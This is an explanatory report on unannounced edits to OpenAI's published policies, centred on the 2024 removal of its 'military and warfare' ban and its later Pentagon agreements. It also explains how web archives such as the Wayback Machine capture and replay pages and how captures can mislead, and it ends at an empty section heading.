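# Silent edits to OpenAI's policies and web pages, and how outsiders detected them

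## What a silent edit is, and which OpenAI texts can be edited

A silent edit is a change to a published text that the publisher either does not mark or marks with a note that omits what mattered. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI rewrote its public rules for customers and dropped a ban on "military and warfare" uses without announcing the removal. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change that week.

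OpenAI publishes its rules, mission and safety commitments mostly on web pages that it can rewrite at any time. Since 2023, journalists, researchers and watchdog groups have found changes that the company did not announce, or logged without saying what it had removed. They found most of these changes by comparing the current page with older saved copies.

An edit is "silent" if readers aren't told about it, whatever the editor's motive. Many edits are trivial. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' policy pages, recorded that OpenAI had replaced the references to three linked articles on its page for the model GPT-5, and rated the change "Low". An edit like that would count as silent if it were unmarked, but no one would have reason to complain about it.

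The definition also covers some edits that carry a note. *Academ-AI* (2024), a study of undisclosed AI text in academic articles, describes a paper that was later edited to remove the leftover chatbot phrase "Regenerate response". The new version carried a statement that the article had "minor changes" with no effect on its academic content. *Academ-AI* considers this closer to a "stealth correction" than to a formal one, because the publisher didn't specify the correction and decided for readers that it was unimportant. The same reasoning applies to a company's policy page. If anything, a reassuring note gives readers less reason to look for the old text than no note at all.

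### Four degrees of disclosure

Edits differ in how much the publisher discloses, and four degrees cover the range:

1. No date and no note. The page with the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), showed no date, version number or list of revisions in June 2026. An edit there would be of the first degree unless OpenAI announced it somewhere else.
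2. A new date only. A harmless example is the help page on which OpenAI explained its latest rule changes. Under the title *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), OpenAI described changes that would take effect on November 20. It later put the text into the past tense and retitled the page *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). The only mark of revision was a line reading "Updated: 22 hours ago", which is not even a fixed date.
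3. A dated note that omits the important change. In the changelog (a dated list of revisions) at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the entry for January 10, 2024 gives clarity and "more service-specific guidance" as the purpose of the rewrite, with no word on military use.
4. A dated note that states the change. The changelog entry for October 21, 2026 names, among other things, approval requirements for national security uses and for businesses that resell access to OpenAI's models.

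The first three degrees are silent edits. The fourth is open revision, however unwelcome the change may be.

Degrees apply to individual changes, so one revision can contain changes of several degrees. In April 2025 OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the public document on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. An appendix to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists twelve key changes, including a decision to handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework. That is disclosure of the fourth degree. But Fortune (2025) reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given further training for a particular purpose). None of the twelve entries mentions this. If Adler read the two versions correctly, the revision also contained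 a third-degree edit.

The line between the third and fourth degrees also depends on a judgment about what was important. In October 2026 OpenAI logged that it had "clarified" its requirements for high-stakes uses. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) had forbidden automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The new rule forbids automating high-stakes "actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions and submissions as well as decisions. A customer whose software files insurance claims might call that a new restriction. This report still counts the edit as fourth degree because the note identifies the rule that changed, though a stricter reader could reasonably rate it lower.

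### Replacing a document and editing a page

Issuing a new document to supersede an old one differs from editing a page in place because both texts then exist, each with its own date, and anyone can compare them. Sites that host scientific papers before peer review generally work this way. Authors may post corrections, but every earlier version stays available with its original date-stamp, as *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) explains. OpenAI does the same with some of its contracts. The superseded *Business terms* (2023) from August of that year still have their own web address, where they are labeled as an archived page.

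Press reports sometimes fail to distinguish overwriting a text from publishing a new one. On April 26, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles guiding the company's work in *Our principles*. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described him as "rewriting" OpenAI's principles. That is fair in a loose sense, but OpenAI had not overwritten the Charter, which was still online in June with its original commitments.

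A new document can still leave readers unsure whether the old one applies. Altman's post does not mention the Charter, so readers can't tell from it which text prevails where the two differ. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, asked the company in September to confirm that it still stood by that commitment.

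### What each kind of text binds OpenAI to

The consequences of an edit depend on the text's status. OpenAI's terms are the clearest contracts. Under the *Terms of Use* (2026), anyone who uses ChatGPT as an individual enters an agreement with an OpenAI company; businesses and developers have separate terms. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists more terms, including those for advertising, merchant feeds and a ChatGPT wallet. The privacy policy is expressly not part of the Terms of Use, though many people would assume it is part of the contract.

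The usage policies are binding through these contracts. Individual users agree to comply with them in the Terms of Use, and the *Business terms* (2023) that OpenAI issued that November incorporate them by reference. The policies mainly bind customers, who can lose access if they break the rules. OpenAI reserves the power to exempt chosen partners from some of the rules, and it can do so without changing the page. The public can also learn from the bans what business OpenAI is prepared to do, which is why outsiders with no contract care when a ban disappears.

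The Charter began as a voluntary statement, but in it OpenAI repeatedly writes "we commit" and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Clark (2018), testifying to the US House of Representatives on OpenAI's behalf, said the Charter "governs" how the organization approaches its mission and submitted a copy with the testimony. That copy is in the House's records, where OpenAI cannot edit it.

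The Charter has had stronger legal backing since October 2025. OpenAI was then turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for not opposing the plan. One condition was that the new corporation use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI also signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which commits it to publish the Charter and gives a San Francisco court jurisdiction over disputes.

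A weakness of this arrangement is that the memorandum and the Delaware announcement both cite the Charter by its web address without reproducing its text. The memorandum puts the words "as published at" before the address, which could mean the wording of October 2025 or whatever the page holds on a given day. The mission is better protected because it is in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, a legal filing. The corporation cannot amend it there without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the California Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents. The memorandum has no comparable rule for the Charter page.

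The Preparedness Framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI calls it a "living document". An internal advisory group reviews proposed changes, and the chief executive or a delegate decides on them. Unlike the Charter page, the framework has a version number and a date, so readers can at least cite a particular text. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond what the law then required.

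California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a law known as SB 53, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) notes that the law carries civil penalties. OpenAI adopted its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, and breaching that framework exposes it to those penalties. The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that this framework is a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It points out that only the Preparedness Framework contains a promise to halt further development of a model once it reaches the most dangerous level of capability. On that reading, OpenAI could delete the promise without editing the framework it adopted to satisfy the law. The law still partly covers the Preparedness Framework, because California also forbids developers to make materially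 false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

System cards are reports that OpenAI publishes with its models on their tests, risks and safeguards. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI voluntarily promises to publish, for major releases, the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing the model. California's law separately requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a developer may use a system card to meet that requirement. A card from 2026 can therefore be both marketing for a launch and a legally required disclosure.

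Launch posts and other blog posts have no such standing in themselves, though they often contain the most current account of what OpenAI does. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI set out new monitoring and security requirements for training its models and said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring them together. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it offered guidelines that it expected to change and mentioned a framework still in preparation. For a time, a reader who wanted to know OpenAI's safety rules had to combine a framework from April 2025 with recent posts. A post's date shows when it was published, but the text may have been edited since.

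Careers pages and statements of company values commit OpenAI to very little. They describe the company as it wants applicants and the public to see it, and edits to them are of interest because they show how that description changes. Policy papers are mostly advice to others. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require AI developers to secure their systems. If OpenAI later edited such a paper, it would not break any of its own rules, but it would make it harder to establish what the company had asked lawmakers to do.

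Tax filings are the hardest of OpenAI's texts to edit silently. OpenAI's nonprofit must file a return each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, usually on Form 990, and must describe its mission there. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who collected these descriptions for 2016 to 2024, notes that they carry legal weight because the IRS can use them to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption. A nonprofit can correct a return only by filing an amended one. Under the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns*, anyone may inspect a return for three years, and an amended return for three years from the date it is filed. The IRS also requires the public copy to be exact. OpenAI has changed its mission description from one year to the next, but each version remains in the record.

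A filing fixes a statement in place, but the company's conduct may still depart from it. OpenAI's returns had long stated that any member of the public could review its governing documents and conflict-of-interest rules. RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024) reports that when WIRED asked for them in late 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a narrow financial statement.

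### Why a web page shows no history

An ordinary web page has no public record of earlier versions comparable to the IRS's file of past returns. When a reader opens a web address, the browser requests whatever the publisher's server now holds there. If the publisher has replaced the text, the reader receives the new version with no trace of the old one. The publisher's own software may well store earlier drafts, but outsiders can see them only if the publisher chooses to show them, as OpenAI does with the "Previous Version" link on its usage policies. A publisher can also replace a PDF by putting a new file at the same address.

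Web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the best known, fill part of this gap by visiting pages and saving copies stamped with the time of each visit. The archive keeps these copies on its own servers, so they do not change when a publisher edits the original page.

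## The removal of the "military and warfare" ban and what followed

Before January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies were mainly a list of prohibited activities. An unofficial copy of the list from February 2023 has fourteen headings, from illegal activity to "High risk government decision-making". The military ban was under the heading for activity with a "high risk of physical harm", next to a separate ban on weapons development.

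The earlier wording can be confirmed without relying on OpenAI or a web archive, because researchers had copied it into their papers. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had GPT-4 and other language models play the leaders of rival nations in simulated wargames. To show that the experiment broke no developer's rules, they printed the relevant ones in an appendix, with "Weapons development" and "Military and warfare" as two items. The paper went online on January 7, three days before OpenAI changed the page. *RedAgent* (2024), a paper on automated attacks against chatbots, gives a longer version of the clause, which also covered running critical infrastructure and content that encourages self-harm.

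The rewrite put four general rules in place of the list and added further rules for particular products. In the copy on the WiredWhite website, the four rules tell users to comply with the law, not to harm themselves or others with the service, not to use its output to harm others, and to respect OpenAI's safeguards. Weapons appear in the second rule, as one example of harm. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces a later copy, which also has a rule on automated decisions in sensitive fields. The main clauses compare as follows:

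| Subject | Before January 10, 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" | No mention |
| Injury and damage | Only the general heading on physical harm | "injure others or destroy property" |
| Self-harm | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it | "promote suicide or self-harm" |
| Critical infrastructure | No managing or operating energy, transportation or water systems | No automated decisions in managing it (wording from the later copy) |
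| Law enforcement and migration | Banned as "High risk government decision-making" | No automated decisions that affect people's rights (wording from the later copy) |

The weapons ban widened slightly to name use as well as development, but nothing replaced the military ban. The old rule had banned military uses whether or not they caused harm, while the new policy banned harmful uses in any field. An army clerk who had ChatGPT summarize a procurement manual was arguably breaking the old rules but was not breaking the new ones.

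### What The Intercept found and how OpenAI replied

The Intercept had asked about the ban eight months before OpenAI removed it. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023), published that May, followed up remarks by an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and satellite analysis to the US military and spy agencies. The official had told a conference in March that the agency was looking at ChatGPT and expected such tools to help its analysts. When The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy in such a case, a spokesperson, Alex Beck, replied with a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

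On January 12, 2024, two days after the rewrite, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed the words "military and warfare." The article was more measured than its headline. The Intercept explained that the deletion was part of a major rewrite, gave OpenAI's stated aim of making the page clearer, and called the practical consequences unclear. It also acknowledged that nothing OpenAI then offered could plausibly kill someone directly. It was concerned about the supporting work a language model could do for an army, such as writing code or processing equipment orders.

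Three experts compared the texts at The Intercept's request. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to legality. She pointed out that much weapons development and warfare is lawful, so requiring users to obey the law does not rule it out. Her argument is weaker for weapons, which the new text still banned, than for other military activities. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected the new wording to let OpenAI support military "operational infrastructures" as long as the work was not weapons development in the narrow sense. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, found the timing notable given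 the use of AI for targeting in Gaza, and said the vague wording left open how OpenAI would enforce the policy.

OpenAI explained the change over several days. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first wrote that the company wanted universal principles that were "easy to remember and apply", since ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix did not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but said that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and that the update would provide "the ability to have these discussions".

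On January 14, Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* included a fuller statement from OpenAI. The company said it was "already working" with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had been "not clear" whether the word "military" in the old policy would have allowed this. The statement also listed "communications surveillance" among the forbidden uses. That phrase does not appear in the four general rules, and the closest instruction there is not to compromise other people's privacy.

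Two days later, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, discussed the change at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said the company previously had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out projects that fitted OpenAI's aims. Besides the DARPA work, Makanju mentioned early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans.

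### The changelog entry that left out the ban

Some accounts of the edit are too simple. The Independent called it "unannounced" but also quoted OpenAI's notice, which said the company had updated its policies "to be more readable" and had added guidance for particular services. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, says that OpenAI, Google and Meta all "quietly removed" their military prohibitions. The Washington Times (2024) wrongly reported that OpenAI had also removed its ban on weapons development.

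OpenAI dated and logged the revision, but in its January 10 changelog entry it mentioned only "clearer" policies and guidance for particular services. A customer who checked the log that day would have learned that the text had changed and could have looked for the differences, but nothing in the entry suggested that OpenAI had removed a ban. On the scale of disclosure this is a third-degree edit, a dated note that omits the important change. It is still a silent edit, although only the deletion was unannounced.

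OpenAI could have briefly reported the end of the military ban in the entry, though one can defend the entry as a fair one-line summary of a long rewrite, since no log can list every altered phrase. The company had used the same log to report dropped requirements before. Its entry for November 9, 2022 begins with the announcement that developers no longer have to register their applications, a change that outsiders had far less reason to care about.

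Even people who track such pages could miss the deletion. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, described the same revision for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The memo covers new rules on collecting sensitive data from users, profanity in the names of customized chatbots, and chatbots built for romantic companionship. It describes the general rules as the "preexisting restrictions", rephrased and with added examples, and does not mention the military. A reader can easily overlook one missing item when a publisher reorganizes a whole page, because nearly every line differs from the old version. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, wrote that the change had gone mostly unnoticed until The Intercept's report.

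### Clarification or permission

OpenAI described the edit mainly as a clarification, which would mean that the old rule already allowed the DARPA work and the new text only made this plainer. Critics saw it as permitting customers to do things the old rule had forbidden.

Some evidence supports reading the edit as a clarification. OpenAI was helping with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which the agency announced in 2023, when the ban was still on the page. If OpenAI's involvement also began that year, the company either thought the ban did not cover defensive software or did not enforce it. The Washington Times reported confusion over whether OpenAI's defense projects broke its own guidelines. Few people would consider it warfare to fix security holes in software that critical infrastructure depends on.

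Makanju's description suggests that the edit changed the policy as well as its wording. A "blanket prohibition" may be too broad, but it isn't unclear, and removing one permits what it used to forbid. In a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, an OpenAI spokesperson said the goal was to provide clarity and also to "allow for military use cases". The new text was also no clearer about whether the rule against harm excluded military use in general, which a military customer would ask first, since OpenAI's spokesperson would not answer that question. If doubt about cybersecurity had been the whole problem, OpenAI could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive work.

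The edit probably both clarified the policy and loosened it, and the loosening was the larger change. It removed a real doubt about a small group of projects, but it also allowed most of what armed forces do short of using weapons and causing injury. We don't know whether OpenAI already had larger contracts in mind, because the only projects it named were the DARPA work and the talks about veterans, neither of them close to a battlefield.

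It is also unknown how much military use the old ban prevented. In January 2024, The Intercept looked through the customized chatbots available from OpenAI and found signs that US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork, so the edit may have changed nothing for them.

### Defense work from 2024

OpenAI's technology reached defense agencies partly through other companies. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024, Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir offered US defense and intelligence agencies technology for use on classified systems, with GPT-4 as a central part. Contract records may not list such work under OpenAI's name, because they name the partner as the contractor.

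In October 2024 OpenAI (2024) set out its approach to national security. It named DARPA, the US Agency for International Development and Los Alamos National Laboratory as partners, and suggested logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm as future uses. It repeated that its usage policies prohibited harming people, destroying property and developing weapons. It also described a formal internal review of each proposed use, which was not in the general rules of January. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI's head of federal partnerships was working on projects with the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

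That summer OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million over two years to develop prototypes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) lists logistics, intelligence and general "warfighting" among the purposes of this and similar deals. OpenAI could hardly have signed such a contract while its policy page still banned "military and warfare" uses.

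OpenAI later restored some control over such work. The October 29, 2025 version of its usage policies required OpenAI's review and approval for any national security or intelligence use. The general rules of January 2024 had no such requirement, so it was apparently added in between. Neither of the two changelog entries from 2025 mentions it. The January entry refers to prohibitions under applicable laws, and the October entry, as it appears in a copy of the policy kept by the software company Databricks, refers to "a universal set of policies" across products. The changelog was as uninformative about this tightened rule as it had been about a loosened one, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that OpenAI writes vague entries specifically to hide relaxations.

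In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be available on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. The Pentagon wanted the technology for "all lawful uses", which would leave OpenAI unable to impose its own limits.

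A contract document from the same period, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, suggests that the Pentagon also wanted a more compliant model. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they turn down as few requests as possible. OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not final. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract with OpenAI. The document is decent evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed.

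### The Pentagon agreement and its dated update

At the end of February, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, reported on February 27 that Altman held to the same limits. That day, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon for the use of its models on classified networks.

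The next day, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), using the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The page lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language quoted on the page is looser. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that other safeguards compensated for this. It would run the models only in the cloud, where it controlled the safety filters, and its security-cleared staff would stay involved.

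On March 2 OpenAI revised the page, this time openly. In a dated update at the top, OpenAI explains that it and the Department had added language to the agreement, and quotes the new clauses. They bar intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. The original post follows, so readers can see what OpenAI added and when.

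The update is disclosure of the fourth degree, on the subject that the 2024 changelog entry left out. It is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its habits, because OpenAI had every reason to draw attention to stronger protections during a public controversy, whereas in January 2024 it was dropping a restriction.

Readers also could not check the new promises against the full contract, which OpenAI had not released. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract contained the provision on intelligence agencies. Carson was not a neutral observer, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. An anonymous former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". The Intercept later obtained the text of the classified agreement, but the government had blacked out the contents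 of its section on "Mission Models".

### The rules in force since November 2026

OpenAI stated its position on military work in more general terms in July 2026, when *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) announced principles for both its existing work with the Department of War and future partnerships. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, decisions about the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They do not "categorically exclude" offensive military operations. Work on targeting is also possible, although systems that automate substantial parts of it require "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its approach has evolved.

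The current usage policies, which OpenAI logged on October 21 and put into effect on November 20, 2026, refer to these principles. They forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They also forbid national security, law enforcement or intelligence uses without OpenAI's review and approval. But OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to some restrictions, case by case, and does not specify in the policy whether the weapons ban is one of them. A targeting system appears to count as weapons use under a plain reading of the ban, so a military customer would presumably need an exception for one.

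The changelog entry is much more informative than the 2024 entry because it mentions both the principles and the need for approval. It could still mislead readers about dates, because the approval rule for national security was already in the October 2025 text and only the law enforcement part was new.

The reference to the principles also gives OpenAI a new way to revise its limits on military work without changing the usage policies or their changelog. The principles are in a separate PDF that shows no date or version number.

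Readers were right to take the January 2024 edit as a sign that OpenAI wanted defense customers. Suchman's guess that OpenAI would support military operations while avoiding weapons also fits the work the company described later that year. The edit removed an obvious contradiction between OpenAI's rules and its business, but it was not the only cause of the company's defense work, since Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to similar Pentagon prototype deals in 2025.

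In 2024 Felix said that the military could not use OpenAI's technology to injure people or destroy property, but by July 2026 the company was prepared to consider offensive operations and targeting. It made this change through contracts and a separate set of principles. The weapons ban stayed in place and had become stricter since 2023, so anyone tracking only that clause would have missed the change.

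## How web archives capture a page and where they fail

The old wording of OpenAI's military ban survives partly because researchers happened to quote it in their papers. Nobody did this for most of OpenAI's pages, so the main evidence of their earlier wording is a capture, a copy that a web archive saved at a recorded time. Captures are usually good evidence, but an archive sometimes saves an error message instead of the page, or later rebuilds the page from parts with different dates. Someone who compares two captures without knowing this can report an edit that never happened.

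### How the Wayback Machine makes a capture

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit in San Francisco, makes most of the Wayback Machine's captures with crawlers, programs that move from page to page by following links. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, describe the process, which in simplified form has five steps:

1. The crawler takes a web address from a queue. The queue begins with a list of starting addresses and grows as the crawler finds new links. A reader can also submit a single address through the archive's "Save Page Now" feature.
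2. The crawler requests the page, and the publisher's server responds with a status code, some headers (lines of technical information) and the content. Code 200 means success, 403 means that the server refused the request, and 404 means that it found no such page.
3. The crawler writes all this to a file in the WARC format, a standard container for archived web material. Images, style sheets and scripts have their own addresses, so the crawler requests and stores each of them separately, sometimes much later.
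4. The archive gives each stored item a timestamp and a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content. Changing a single character of the content produces a different digest.
5. The archive adds the item to an index, which the Wayback Machine searches when someone looks up an address.

Most of this crawling uses Heritrix, a fast program that downloads files without running the scripts in them. Save Page Now instead loads the page in a browser, which is slower but also collects the files that the page's scripts fetch (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023, *Right HTML, Wrong JSON*).

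The timestamp has up to 14 digits, for the year, month, day, hour, minute and second, according to the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs* (2013). It is in universal time, so a page saved at 5 p.m. in San Francisco on January 10 is dated January 11. This matters when a publisher's changelog gives only a day.

An index entry typically contains the address, timestamp, file type, status code, digest and length, according to the *CDXJ Server API* documentation for pywb, a replay program that many archives use. The index can list more captures than the calendar that most visitors use. For example, Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, shows only one capture per hour on its calendar pages by default.

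Digests make it easy to find identical captures, since two items with the same digest hold the same data. But a page can have different digests without having changed. Aturban and colleagues point out that the archive computes the digest from the data as stored, so a compressed and an uncompressed copy of the same page have different digests.

The last stage is replay. When a visitor opens a capture, the software retrieves the stored page, rewrites its links to lead to other captures, and adds a banner with the date. It then looks for the page's images and other parts, and if the archive has no copy of a part from the same second, it uses the nearest one in time, before or after. NPR's homepage of June 18, 2018, for example, replays with a logo that the crawler saved three minutes after the page. Visitors can usually get the page's original code by typing "id_" after the timestamp in the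 capture's address.

### The Memento standard and other archives

Memento is a standard way to request a page from an archive as it was at a given time. A program sends the page's address and the desired date, and the archive returns the nearest capture, labeled with the date it was made. The program can also request a list of every capture of the page. Most public archives support Memento, so tools such as MemGator can merge the lists from many of them.

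Using MemGator in November 2022, Weigle and colleagues counted 483,611 captures of CNN's homepage in the Wayback Machine from after April 24, 2015. They found 3,276 on archive.today and 139 on Perma.cc. The smaller archives are useful mainly as independent second copies, made by different methods. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, studied how eight archives work by asking each of them to save about 195 specially built pages. Their results and those of Aturban and colleagues give this comparison:

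| | Wayback Machine | archive.today | Perma.cc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Internet Archive | Unknown | Harvard Library Innovation Lab |
| What starts a capture | A crawler or a user's request | A user's request | An account holder's request, with a charge after the first ten |
| What the archive keeps | The page with its scripts | The finished appearance, without scripts | The page with its scripts |
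| Original code | Available | Not available | Available, with email addresses masked |
| Crawler addresses observed | 19, all in the US | 47, in several countries | 4, all in the US |

archive.today runs a page's scripts once, while it makes the capture, and stores the result in fixed form. That suits policy pages well, because their readers only need the text. The drawback is that nobody knows who runs it, so a careful researcher would prefer to have a Wayback Machine or Perma.cc capture as well.

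### Captures without the text

Many sites now send the browser a nearly empty page and a script that fetches the text from somewhere else. A crawler that doesn't run scripts saves the page without that text. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia covered its site with a protest against SOPA, a US anti-piracy bill, and the Internet Archive crawled it that day. *Exploring the Intersections of Web Science and Accessibility* (2019) recounts that the protest screen does not appear in the replayed capture because a script produced it.

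*PixelConfig* (2026) compared samples of 1,000 popular websites and 1,000 health websites with their latest Wayback Machine captures, looking for a tracking code from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Of the sites that had the code live, about 51% of the popular ones and 40% of the health ones lacked it in the capture. These rates probably overstate the risk to policy wording, since tracking code is a script and policy text is often part of the page itself.

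The best check is to search the capture's original code for the sentence in question. If the sentence is there, the crawler saved it at the time in the timestamp. If it appears only in the replay, a script has loaded it from a separate file that may have a different date.

Bot protection causes a similar loss. Many publishers filter out automated visitors, and a blocked crawler saves the refusal or verification screen as if it were the page. *PixelConfig* reports about 80 pages that had tracking code on the live site but not in the capture. Eight of these captures were error pages with messages such as "Access Denied", and in four others the archive had saved only its own frame and toolbar. In a diff (a computed comparison of two versions), a failed capture of a policy page looks as if the publisher had deleted the entire policy.

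The status code in the index often reveals such a capture, as does a sudden drop in its length. The status code returned with a replayed page is less reliable. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) describes an archive that replayed a 2012 capture of the White House homepage with a success code, although the White House server had refused the crawler's request. Comparing captures from the days before and after also helps, because a publisher is unlikely to delete a policy and then restore it word for word.

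### Replays that mix dates or versions

A replayed page shows only the date its main file was saved, even when its other parts are much older or newer. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) reported many pages whose parts the crawler had saved more than a year apart. These gaps are harmless for a logo that never changes, but they make a weather map or a headline misleading.

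CNN's homepage is the best-measured example. In April 2015 CNN began using a script to load everything below the main story, and the Archive's crawlers seldom saved the files the script requested. Weigle and colleagues examined 17,017 captures made between May 23, 2015 and July 21, 2016. In 14,178 of them, or 83%, the nearest saved copy of the section below the main story was saved more than two days before or after the date on the banner. The gap reached 90 days in October 2015. The main story was also sometimes wrong. In a sample of 600 captures spread over ten months, 45 replayed with the same headline from the Democratic convention of July 2016, including some the Archive had made in September 2015.

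The problem shrank once the crawlers began saving those files regularly. Of 154,917 captures from July 2016 to September 2022, only 526, about one in 300, had a gap of more than two days. CNN's homepage is also an extreme case because it changes all day, while a usage policy may stay the same for months. An archived policy page that loads its text by script could still show the wrong version of the wording, and a policy clause, unlike a news headline, contains no hint of its date.

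Since 2017, the Wayback Machine's banner has had an "About this capture" panel, which lists a page's parts and how much earlier or later each was captured than the main file. The panel is the first place to check for mismatched dates, but when Weigle and colleagues examined it, it omitted the type of data file that carried CNN's stories. Searching the page's original code also works when the panel omits a file.

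Redirects can take a reader to a different capture from the one requested. In November 2017, Aturban and colleagues requested the August 2008 capture of a church's homepage and received it. When they repeated the request six weeks later, the Wayback Machine sent them to a 2009 capture with different content. Publishers also redirect visitors, for instance when they move a policy to a new address, and the archive saves the redirect instead of the page's text. In both cases, readers can detect the redirect by comparing the timestamp and address in the address bar with the ones they requested.

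The text that an archive captures can also depend on the crawler's country. CNN sends visitors from outside the United States to its international edition, so foreign archives mostly hold that version. Servers can choose a language from the preferences a browser sends. If OpenAI showed different terms to European and American visitors at the same address, a Wayback Machine capture from a US crawler could differ from an archive.today capture made through a European one, even if OpenAI had not edited the page. To avoid mistaking such a difference for an edit, a researcher can compare captures from the same archive and check that the language, any region code in the address and the OpenAI company named in the text match.

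Web archives capture a PDF separately from the page that links to it, so the two captures can come from different dates. For example, a crawler might save a page in March and the linked PDF in June, after the publisher has replaced the file at the same address. A reader who clicks the link on the March page then gets the June file, because it is the capture closest in date. The reader would be unlikely to notice if the PDF is undated, like OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships. Researchers can check for changes by looking up the PDF's address in the archive's index and comparing the digests of its captures. A new digest shows that the file changed, although the publisher may only have exported the same text again.

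### Replays that change after the capture

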